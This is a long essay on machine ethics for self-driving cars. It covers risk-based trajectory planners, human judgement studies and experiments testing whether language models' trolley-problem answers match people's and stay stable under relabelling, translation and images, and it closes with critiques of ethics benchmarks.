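Roff argues that the ethics of a self-driving car lies in its value function. Engineers decide what earns a reward and how to trade one goal against another. If the reward for arriving early outweighs the penalty for passing close to a cyclist, the car will pass close to cyclists every day, whatever rule it has for crashes. Roff also argues that trolley cases are no use for training, because someone must decide the right answer before the system can learn it.

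The second argument proves too much because it applies equally to ordinary driving. Someone also has to decide how large the penalty for passing close to a cyclist should be, and that number can't be derived mathematically either. Roff's stronger point is that the trolley debate has drawn attention to a choice that cars will rarely face and away from choices that engineers already have to make.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes such choices explicit. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. As the car drives, the software repeats four steps:

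1. Generate many possible trajectories and estimate the risk to each road user on each one.
2. Sort the trajectories into classes. The best class contains those that avoid a collision and keep the risk below a set maximum.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best class available, combining risk, travel time and comfort.
4. Follow the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then start again.

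If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum risk, the car stays behind, however long the delay. If every trajectory would exceed the maximum, the planner ignores travel time and comfort and compares only the risks. A trolley-style dilemma would be one of these cases, so the planner needs no special procedure for it.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and those predictions give the probability. The harm estimate comes from a statistical model of American crash records and depends largely on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 42 kilometres per hour hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by

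1,500 / (1,500 + 75) × 42 = 40 kilometres per hour,

and the car's by only 2. The pedestrian therefore gets a much higher harm score without anyone having to say that pedestrians matter more. The model leaves out age and gender, as Germany's Rule 9 would require, and it takes no position on whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

To compare trajectories, the planner adds three weighted quantities: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It then subtracts an amount for people who are responsible for the danger. The invented example below shows why the weights matter. It assumes the greatest possible harm is the same on both trajectories and nobody is at fault.

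| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move further out |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Average risk | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Difference in risk | 0.040 | 0 |
| Average plus difference | 0.070 | 0.035 |

A planner that minimised only the average risk would pass close to the cyclist. It would move out if the average and the difference had equal weights, and even if the difference had only a seventh of the average's weight. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests but don't recommend particular values. They want society to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and they suggest starting with user studies. Public opinion would then help decide how cars share out risk, instead of which types of people they spare.

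The deduction for responsibility is the hardest part to justify. The planner reduces the weight on a person's risk if that person is breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. It also assigns some responsibility to every motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* argues that drivers choose an activity that threatens others, so it may be fair for them to bear more of the risk. But Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who has run into the road to escape an attacker.

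They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" one that minimised only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, but other people's was significantly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. The accident results are less clear, because there were few accidents and the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test.

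### What has followed the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the same journal. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, describe the debate that followed. Objections include that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can conflict. The cyclist example above shows such a conflict, since the trajectory with the lower average risk distributes risk less equally. The equality term is zero whenever everyone's risk is the same, so it improves if the planner raises the safest person's risk without helping anyone else. Only the other terms in the sum discourage this.

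Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, the planner rates the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's intended path, but the move surprises the other driver. Their own planner also estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. In one simulation, the car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when they didn't.

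The researchers simulated 683 scenarios and compared a planner that balanced everyone's perspective with one that considered only its own car's. The balanced planner raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the average score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic planner, which ignored the car's own perspective, did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger. These scores are the planner's own estimates, not counts of injuries. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how other road users predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage.

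Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) uses the risk formula from Geisslinger and colleagues to train a driving system by trial and reward. The system maximises its driving reward while keeping its expected total ethical risk below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training replays them more often. On recordings of real traffic, the system reduced ethical risk more than the comparison methods did and still drove well. Whoever sets the limit decides how much danger the car may impose on others to make better progress, which is the sort of choice Roff wanted people to examine.

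### Judging ordinary drivers

In another line of research, people judge everyday driving. It uses the agent-deed-consequence model, in which a moral judgement combines assessments of the person, the act and the result. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) first tested the model on judgements about traffic, with 274 people who had at least a master's degree in philosophy.

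In one of the two stories, a parent is late driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up, and either gets the child to school or has a minor accident, which makes eight versions. In the other story, a man takes his mother's cat to the vet. Each participant read one version of each story and rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The scale lets people record a mild or uncertain judgement, which a forced choice does not.

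All three factors had a significant effect. The act explained about 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, the driver's character 5 per cent and the result 4 per cent. Their effects also depended on one another. A good result raised the rating by 2.1 points when the driver was a good person but by only 0.8 when the driver was a bad one, so a fixed weight would fail here too. Most of the evidence comes from the school story, because the cat story explained very little of the variation.

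Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, repeated the experiment with 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. In a second study, 146 students watched 15 scenes each on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each factor added to the average rating. For the students, it uses their personal ratings rather than their ratings of what society would accept.

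| Participants | Good driver, not bad | Rule kept, not broken | Good result, not bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025) | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| Ethicists, video (2026) | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Students, 360-degree screen (2026) | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The first two rows differ on traffic rules, although the samples were similar and the stories nearly identical. Keeping to the rules had the largest positive effect in the first study and a negative effect in the second. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that the ethicists may have seen the violations as trivial. Realistic scenarios evidently don't guarantee stable data. A model would learn either to respect stop signs or that ignoring them is slightly better, depending on which study's answers it was trained on.

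Character had a positive effect in every row, but it is hard to apply to a car. The bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was cruel to a stray dog, and software has no equivalent history. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as how hard it brakes or whether it gives way, could stand in for character. They didn't test this, and all the drivers in the stories were human.

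The stories also tell participants how each journey ended. A car has to act on probabilities, before anyone knows the result. People tend to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk, a problem that philosophers call moral luck and that Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge. A car trained on such ratings might treat a reckless manoeuvre as acceptable because it happened to end well.

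In both studies, the researchers also asked participants whether they generally cared most about character, duties or consequences. They found no significant evidence that the answers affected how much weight participants gave each factor. People with different moral theories may therefore agree about ordinary driving, although agreement is easier when the worst result is a dented car and a missed day of school.

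### Twenty-nine kinds of everyday dilemma

In all these studies, researchers still begin by deciding what a moral problem looks like. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) instead started with posts from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma, labelled 5,090 posts by hand, and trained a model to label all 369,161.

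A post could contain several types. The most common type, doing something that another person in a relationship disapproves of, appeared in 44 per cent of posts. Overreacting to someone's behaviour appeared in 36 per cent, failing to do what someone in a relationship expects in 24 per cent, and harming or offending someone by accident in 23 per cent. The list also includes broken promises, secrets, rudeness and unfair ways of splitting the rent. About four posts in five mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as one with a mother, a boyfriend or a manager.

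The forum's users can also say that everyone is at fault or that nobody is, whereas a forced choice would only let them blame the writer or the other person. They judged dishonesty more harshly than deliberate harm, with an average of 45 per cent negative verdicts for cheating and 39 per cent for intentional harm. Serious violence leaves little room for doubt and seldom appears on the forum, so these figures don't show that people think cheating is worse than violence.

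Reddit's users are younger than the general population, so Yudkin and colleagues also asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they worried they had been in the wrong. The types that were common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), although accidental harm was now the most common type. The catalogue shows that training a model only on who should die in a crash covers a small part of moral life, though it can't be used to decide what a car should do at a junction.

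### Rare cases still need a rule

Defenders of trolley scenarios can accept most of this. Awad and colleagues say in their manuscript that dividing up possible harm is a more common problem than dividing up certain harm, but they argue that unavoidable crashes need a rule agreed in advance, however rare they are. They also think it is extremely hard to estimate how often drivers face such dilemmas, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them.

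Simplification also has a scientific purpose. Lin compares the scenarios to a stress test that isolates particular questions, such as whether numbers matter or whether killing is worse than letting die. If a scenario varied the probability of a crash, the severity of the injuries and the age of the victims all at once, it would be hard to tell how any of them affected a respondent's choice. The more realistic traffic stories have this problem, since nobody can say which detail made the ethicists prefer drivers who broke the rules.

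Even if self-driving cars need a rule for crashes, it may not have to be detailed. Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025) reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. Hölzer replies that engineers are missing from the discussion, and he warns against assuming that a car able to drive itself in one environment can do so everywhere. He argues that the default in a crash should be to brake, not to swerve. This rule doesn't require a list of characters or an estimate of anyone's age. Braking would sometimes kill more people than swerving, so the rule's supporters have to argue that simple, predictable behaviour justifies the extra deaths.

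Braking doesn't help with the choices that cars make all the time, such as where to drive within a lane. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent for a car that would move away from a truck on one side even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other. The patent also covers leaving more room for vulnerable road users. It shows that engineers have considered both options, though cars on the road may not use either.

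Such a choice starts to resemble a trolley problem when it is repeated often enough. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists a billion times (an invented figure) and its engineers can choose between two lane positions.

| | Closer to the cyclist | Closer to oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cyclist dies, per overtaking | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance that a car occupant dies, per overtaking | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million |
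| Expected deaths of cyclists | 30 | 10 |
| Expected deaths of car occupants | 10 | 20 |

Moving the fleet's cars away from cyclists saves 20 cyclists and leads to ten more occupant deaths, although no car ever has to choose between two people. Krügel and Uhl call cases like this "statistical trolleys", and say that results from trolley surveys apply to everyday traffic only if we view traffic this way. Even then, they add, the surveys give no guidance on how to weigh a likely minor collision against an unlikely fatal one. The engineers who choose the lane position also don't know who the victims will be, so they can't use the Moral Machine's weights for girls, executives and old men.

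## Testing whether the learned judgements hold in new cases

The best models of the Moral Machine data predict about 77 per cent of held-out choices, but the scenarios behind those choices come from the same generator as the training data, with the same brake failure and the same 20 types of character.

Suppose one model has learned to save as many people as possible, and another has learned the same rule with the exception that it must never use someone's body to save others. In the Moral Machine nobody's death helps to save anyone else, so the exception never applies and the two models give identical answers. Their held-out accuracy would stay identical however many more of these crash scenarios were added, but in Footbridge only the first model would push the man.

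Transfer is how well judgements learned from one kind of case hold in other kinds. To measure it, a tester has to change something that the training data kept fixed. The change can be as small as relabelling the same two options or as large as moving from car crashes to lost wallets. Relabelling should not change the answer, so a tester can detect a failure without human data. But the answer often should change when the harm is caused in a new way, as it does for most people in Footbridge, so the tester then needs to know how people judge the new cases.

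The most direct test would train a model on trolley choices alone and then ask it about different kinds of cases. Models fitted to the Moral Machine's tabular data can't be tested this way, because their only inputs are counts of characters and a few facts about the road. Language models can read any story, and researchers have given trolley scenarios to dozens of them. But these models learned from general text, so the results show whether general training produces human-like answers to dilemmas and whether those answers are stable, not what a model can learn from trolley choices. The training text probably also included articles about the trolley problem and the Moral Machine's findings, so a model may be repeating what it has read about people's preferences.

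### Fifty-two language models and the Moral Machine

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) was the first large test and covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each model received the scenarios as text and had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models from 2023 and 2024, all now superseded. Most answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each.

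For every model, the researchers calculated the same nine average effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for the website's visitors. They then measured the distance between the two lists:

D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is the model's effect for feature i and hᵢ is the human one. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on all nine features has a distance of √(9 × 0.09) = 0.9.

GPT-4 came closest, with a distance of 0.6 for its January 2024 version. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while two small Gemma 2 models had distances of about 2. Newer versions were not reliably closer. One update to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 doubled its distance, from 0.8 to 1.6.

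Many models showed the same biases as people, but much more strongly. GPT-4's effects for species and number were above 0.9, against 0.6 to 0.7 for people, and its effect for sparing women over men was 0.4, against 0.1 for people. Other models showed the opposite bias to people on some features. Claude 3 Opus tended to spare passengers over pedestrians, less fit people over fitter ones, and low-status characters over high-status ones.

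As a baseline, a model that chose at random in every scenario would have nine effects of zero. Its distance from people would be about 1.2, based on the study's rounded human effects. The median distance was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open ones, so about half of the open models were no closer to people than random choice would be.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and found that larger models came closer to human judgements. The distance falls roughly in proportion to size to the power of −0.1, so a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of commercial models were outside estimates. Models that reason at length before answering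 were also closer, especially the small ones. A later release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is a short period for detecting a trend.

### Changing the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test on the smallest Llama 2 model and got almost the same results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

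A model that always picks (B) should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg looked for a fault in the scenarios. They found that the generator had not balanced the two options. In about three-quarters of the age scenarios, "Case 1" favoured the old. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer old people to young ones and, for the same reason, pets to humans and men to women.

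The 52-model study followed the earlier method for generating scenarios, so the same imbalance may have distorted its results. The effect would be largest for models with a strong bias towards one label, which were mostly small models in Oh and Demberg's tests. One small model chose "Case 2" 99 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B split its answers 46 to 53. Larger models may therefore have done better partly because they had less label bias. Strong label bias could also explain why some models' answers were further from people's than random answers would be.

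Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced options and gave them to four open models in 16 forms, combining eight wordings with two kinds of label. Some wordings swapped the options or the labels, changed the punctuation between sections, or turned the instruction into a question. Another asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving.

| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 forms |
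|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.61% |

The last column sets a very strict standard. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing an answer, only 21 per cent of answers would stay the same across all 15. Some answers also changed for reasons other than wording, because the models ran at a setting that adds some randomness to each answer. The table of changed answers has no row for repeating an identical prompt, so it doesn't show how many changes were random. Randomness can't explain the largest effects, though. Mistral 7B changed its answer 78 per cent of the time when the order of the two options was reversed, because it kept choosing the same label.

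Rewording the prompt changed answers about some features more than others. For each of six features, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the groups differed only in that feature, and compared answers to three versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's three answers disagreed in 16 per cent of the choices between humans and pets, 22 per cent of those between more and fewer people, 59 per cent of those about age and 70 per cent of those about gender. Three random choices between two groups would disagree 75 per cent of the time. The model's preferences for humans and for larger groups therefore largely hold when the prompt is reworded, but its answers about gender are close to random.

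As a control, the researchers wrote scenarios in which one option killed people and the other spared them. The models were highly accurate on these across the different wordings, so they understood the task. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because we would also expect unstable answers from a model with no preference between two similar groups. The kidney study showed that people also change their answers to hard questions, but they did so over days, not because a number had been replaced with a letter.

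The reworded prompts were tested only on open models from 2023 and 2024. Oh and Demberg ran GPT-4 on the balanced scenarios, but not with the reworded prompts.

### The same dilemma in 107 languages

For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 short scenarios in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Presenting the two options in both orders made 98,440 prompts. Each prompt ended in the middle of a sentence about whom the car should save, which pushed the model to name a group. The researchers tested 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

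They recorded how often a model spared humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, women over men, fit people over less fit ones, and high-status characters over low-status ones. They then measured the distance between these six shares and those of Moral Machine visitors from countries where people speak the language. The distance ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, and GPT-4o mini was furthest from the visitors' choices.

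GPT-4o mini's main fault was being too decisive. It saved humans over animals every time, whereas people do so only most of the time. The table below shows how much this worsens the score. It converts the rounded human effects from the 52-model study into shares, and compares two imaginary models, one that chooses by coin toss and one that always sides with the majority.

| | People | Coin toss | Always the majority's choice |
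|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| More over fewer | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| Young over old | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| High over low status | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Fit over less fit | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Women over men | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| Distance from people | 0 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

By this measure, the coin is closer to people than the model that agrees with most of them on every feature. The other model is more accurate, though. If each feature came up equally often, it would match 70 per cent of individual answers, and the coin would match 50 per cent. The distance is a sensible measure for a model meant to represent a divided population, but it is less suitable for a car, which has to do one thing or the other.

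The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. For most models, scores were not related to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's answers gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages.

People's preferences differ between countries, so a different answer in another language is not necessarily a mistake. Comparing the answers in each language with the preferences of its speakers allows for this, but only roughly, because many countries have several languages and the Moral Machine recorded visitors' locations, not their languages. Some differences could also come from the translations, although Jin and colleagues had online workers check translation quality in 44 languages.

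Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each prompt on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent that coin tosses would produce. This is much higher than Oh and Demberg's 1.28 and 12.61 per cent, but agreement among four answers out of five is far easier to reach than agreement among 16. Jin and colleagues also removed the randomness from the models' answers and did not use numbered or lettered labels.

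### From text to pictures

A car's cameras provide images of who is in the road, rather than a written summary. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether six models that accept images give the same answers when dilemmas are presented as pictures as when they are presented as text. Their program draws each dilemma as a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description written inside the picture. It produced 84,240 samples covering 23 dilemmas.

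The models faced each dilemma in three forms:

- as plain text
- as a caption, which the model had written itself after looking at the picture and copying out the words in it
- as the picture alone

Comparing the text with the caption shows the effect of extra detail, and comparing the caption with the picture shows the effect of answering from an image.

One experiment varied how many people would live and die. When the dilemma was presented as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time if this would save one person and kill ten, and about 60 per cent of the time if it would save ten and kill one. When the dilemma was presented as a picture, the model acted 30 to 35 per cent of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA 1.6, an older research model, rarely acted in text but did so almost every time in pictures. The strong preferences in text for humans over animals and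 for children over adults also nearly disappeared in pictures. Captions had a much smaller effect than pictures.

Yang and colleagues compare this with human psychology, suggesting that pictures trigger fast, intuitive processing that overrides slower reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the models make little use of the words in the pictures when deciding, even though all six could copy them out with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Only the caption version includes a separate reading step. Asking a model to copy out the text first, with the picture still in view, would help to separate the two explanations.

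Moral Machine visitors showed a milder form of this problem, as those who opened the written descriptions had stronger preferences. The problem was also less severe in some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent between formats in several of the experiments, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one.

### Changing how the harm comes about

These tests change only how the story is presented. A harder test, following Foot and Thomson, keeps the numbers at five and one but changes how the one person comes to die.

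*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, published in October 2026, examines a small model from 2024. It uses 15 prompts that vary the mechanism, such as a lever, a crowbar, a laser sensor, a bribed bystander, a hypnotic trigger or a military order, while the people stay anonymous. Another 16 prompts keep the lever and vary who the people are. The choice may be between five strangers and the respondent's sibling, for example, or between five convicted criminals and one law-abiding citizen, and each pairing also appears with the roles reversed.

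The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 cases, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. It also expressed less confidence in several of the cases about identity. But there is only one answer per prompt, and a model with a fixed 61 per cent chance of recommending intervention, regardless of the story, would also recommend it in about 19 cases on average. The 15 mechanisms differ mainly in how someone redirects or stops the trolley, not in whether the one person's body is needed to stop it, and some add a different wrong, such as bribery. Comparing them therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect.

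The study also examined the model's artificial neurons, using a tool that writes a description of what each one responds to. About 5 per cent of the active neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and this share was similar for trolley cases and for questions about policy. However, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third among all active neurons in the trolley cases, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Neurons linked to details of the setting, such as levers, also ranked high. It is not known whether either group affects the model's answer. Finding out would require switching neurons off and seeing what changes.

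The picture experiments provide better evidence about mechanisms, because the program could make the harm a means or a side effect across many dilemmas. In text, making the harm a means multiplied Llama 3.2 90B's odds of acting by about 0.66, so the model had learned from general text a distinction that the Moral Machine's columns can't record. The factor was 0.79 with captions and 1.06 with pictures, so the reduction disappeared with pictures. GPT-4o mini showed no significant reduction even in text. Yang and colleagues compare the models' answers across formats but not with people's answers to the same dilemmas, so the figures don't show whether Llama's reduction in text is too large or too small.

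### Wallets, ventilators and trolleys

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) went further beyond trolley problems. They gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, in versions since replaced, 12 scenarios from earlier research on 1,675 Iranians who speak Persian and English. Some were trolley cases. In others, a hospital director must decide whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients, someone finds a wallet and needs the money, or a job applicant considers lying on a résumé.

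Barabadi and colleagues found that both models switched between judging by outcomes and keeping to moral rules, depending on the scenario, although many people expect a machine to favour the best total outcome. A model's verdict on a trolley case therefore poorly predicted its verdicts on other scenarios.

The design makes it hard to tell why the models switched. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, some had three options, and some used a rating from 1 to 7, so the answer format changed along with the subject. The contrast between outcomes and rules also fits some scenarios badly. Someone who keeps the money from a lost wallet is usually being selfish rather than trying to maximise the total good. And 12 scenarios are too few to show which features of a case matter.

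### Learning from everyday judgements

Researchers can train a model directly on ordinary moral questions rather than rely on trolley judgements to carry over to ordinary life. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020, with short questions about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday right and wrong. They left out cases on which people disagreed, so the remaining questions, unlike trolley dilemmas, have agreed answers. Language models soon learned to answer many of them, but the best model's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on a harder test made up of questions that models tended to get wrong. Even within one dataset, an ordinary held-out score overstated how much the models had learned.

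Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million of the public's judgements of short descriptions, drawn from five existing collections. Its verdicts could change with details that a list of character counts cannot record. For example, it labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong.

Delphi also made errors typical of learning from short phrases. Users found that adding pleasant-sounding words could reverse an obvious verdict, so that Delphi approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". The added words changed the answer too much, unlike in the bear example, where the change was about right. A test made up of ordinary phrases would not have revealed this problem.

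A revised account of Delphi, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes the system as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalised better than language models not trained for this task, but had pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Earlier research cited by Oh and Demberg similarly found that Delphi's judgements matched liberal Western views and put personal autonomy above community and religious purity.

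Broad and narrow datasets have opposite weaknesses. According to Jin and colleagues, ETHICS has three to seven human answers per question, which is enough to show that people agree about an easy case but too few to distinguish a 60 per cent preference from an 80 per cent one. The Moral Machine measures such differences very precisely, but only for a few features of one kind of crash. Everyday judgements seem a better starting point for a system that must handle varied situations, because more of those situations will resemble something in its training data. They help less with hard cases, because a dataset that drops disputed questions gives a model few such examples to learn from.

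### What a score on a dilemma measures

Each of these scores compares a model's answers either with its own answers to another version of the question or with people's answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that there is nothing else to compare them with.

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a way of measuring performance on it. Benchmarks work for photographs because a picture of a dog has a correct label. Philosophers such as Foot and Thomson used dilemmas to find principles that explain why intuitions differ between cases. LaCroix writes the result as a conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then this principle explains why. The conditional doesn't establish that throwing the switch is right. In his view, a moral dilemma has no right answer by design, so using one to check whether a machine behaves ethically is a category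 mistake.

The claim that there is no right answer is stronger than the argument requires. Thomson thought that pushing the man off the bridge was wrong, and she used that judgement as a premise. Some Moral Machine scenarios, such as a choice between four people and a cat, are hardly dilemmas. LaCroix's objection still stands if the hard cases merely have no agreed answer, because the tester then has to take the answers from a contested moral theory or a survey. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could be used to check a machine if one theory were known to be correct. If that theory were utilitarianism, for example, a tester could check whether the machine had added up the benefits properly.

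LaCroix objects that researchers often present facts about what people choose as facts about what is ethical, and that the two become harder to tell apart as this habit spreads. Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is then the best standard available, which makes the Moral Machine the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it does not answer his objection.

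LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) extend the argument in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, and conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A test of how ethical a system is needs moral facts to compare it with.
2. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.
3. If they don't exist, the test can measure only agreement with attitudes or conventions.
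4. If they do exist, a survey still records opinions, which may be a poor guide to them.
5. Even perfect labels would not cover the endless variety of rare situations that a system can meet.

They consider the objection that a program can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns don't exist, so it might also learn morality without moral facts. They answer that pictures of unicorns do exist and people largely agree on what a unicorn looks like, while there is no such agreement in ethics. A program could learn a society's conventions, but nothing more objective than that.

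The fifth step proves less than the others. Passing a driving test is some evidence that a person can drive, even though no test covers every road. A high score is also some evidence, but rare situations are a good reason not to treat it as a guarantee, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone. Calling a car ethical then means that its choices match those of certain people, and a buyer can ask which people. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose car scored well on Moral Machine data could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, although the test measured only how closely the car's choices matched those of the website's visitors.

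Researchers who use these scores can reply that they claim to measure only agreement with people. Jin and colleagues state that their human data describe people's responses and do not prescribe how a system should act. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment* defends the method similarly, arguing that when reasonable people differ and no objectively correct answer exists, recording the strength of each preference preserves information that a single "correct" label would throw away.

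That is a good defence of the measurement, but some of the conclusions go beyond it. bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions", when what they measured was distance from the website's visitors. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Take a model that ignores age, gender, fitness and status, as Germany's Rule 9 would require, and matches people exactly on everything else. Its distance would be

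√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.62,

about the same as that of GPT-4, the closest of the 52 models. If the model then began to favour the young as strongly as people do, its distance would fall to 0.37, and the study's wording would make that a better ethical decision.

LaCroix doesn't want machine ethics to give up dilemmas. He accepts stand-in measures when they really represent what researchers care about and when researchers remember what they are measuring. Dilemmas can also show which changes in a case alter a machine's judgement, as they do for human judgement in philosophy. A tester can give a language model Switch and Footbridge, then repeat both with new labels, in another language and as pictures. If the answer depends on whether the man's body stops the trolley, the model has picked up a distinction that philosophers take seriously. But an answer that changes when an option is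 called "(B)" instead of "Case 2" shows that something is wrong with the model, even if the tester doesn't know whether anyone should push the man.
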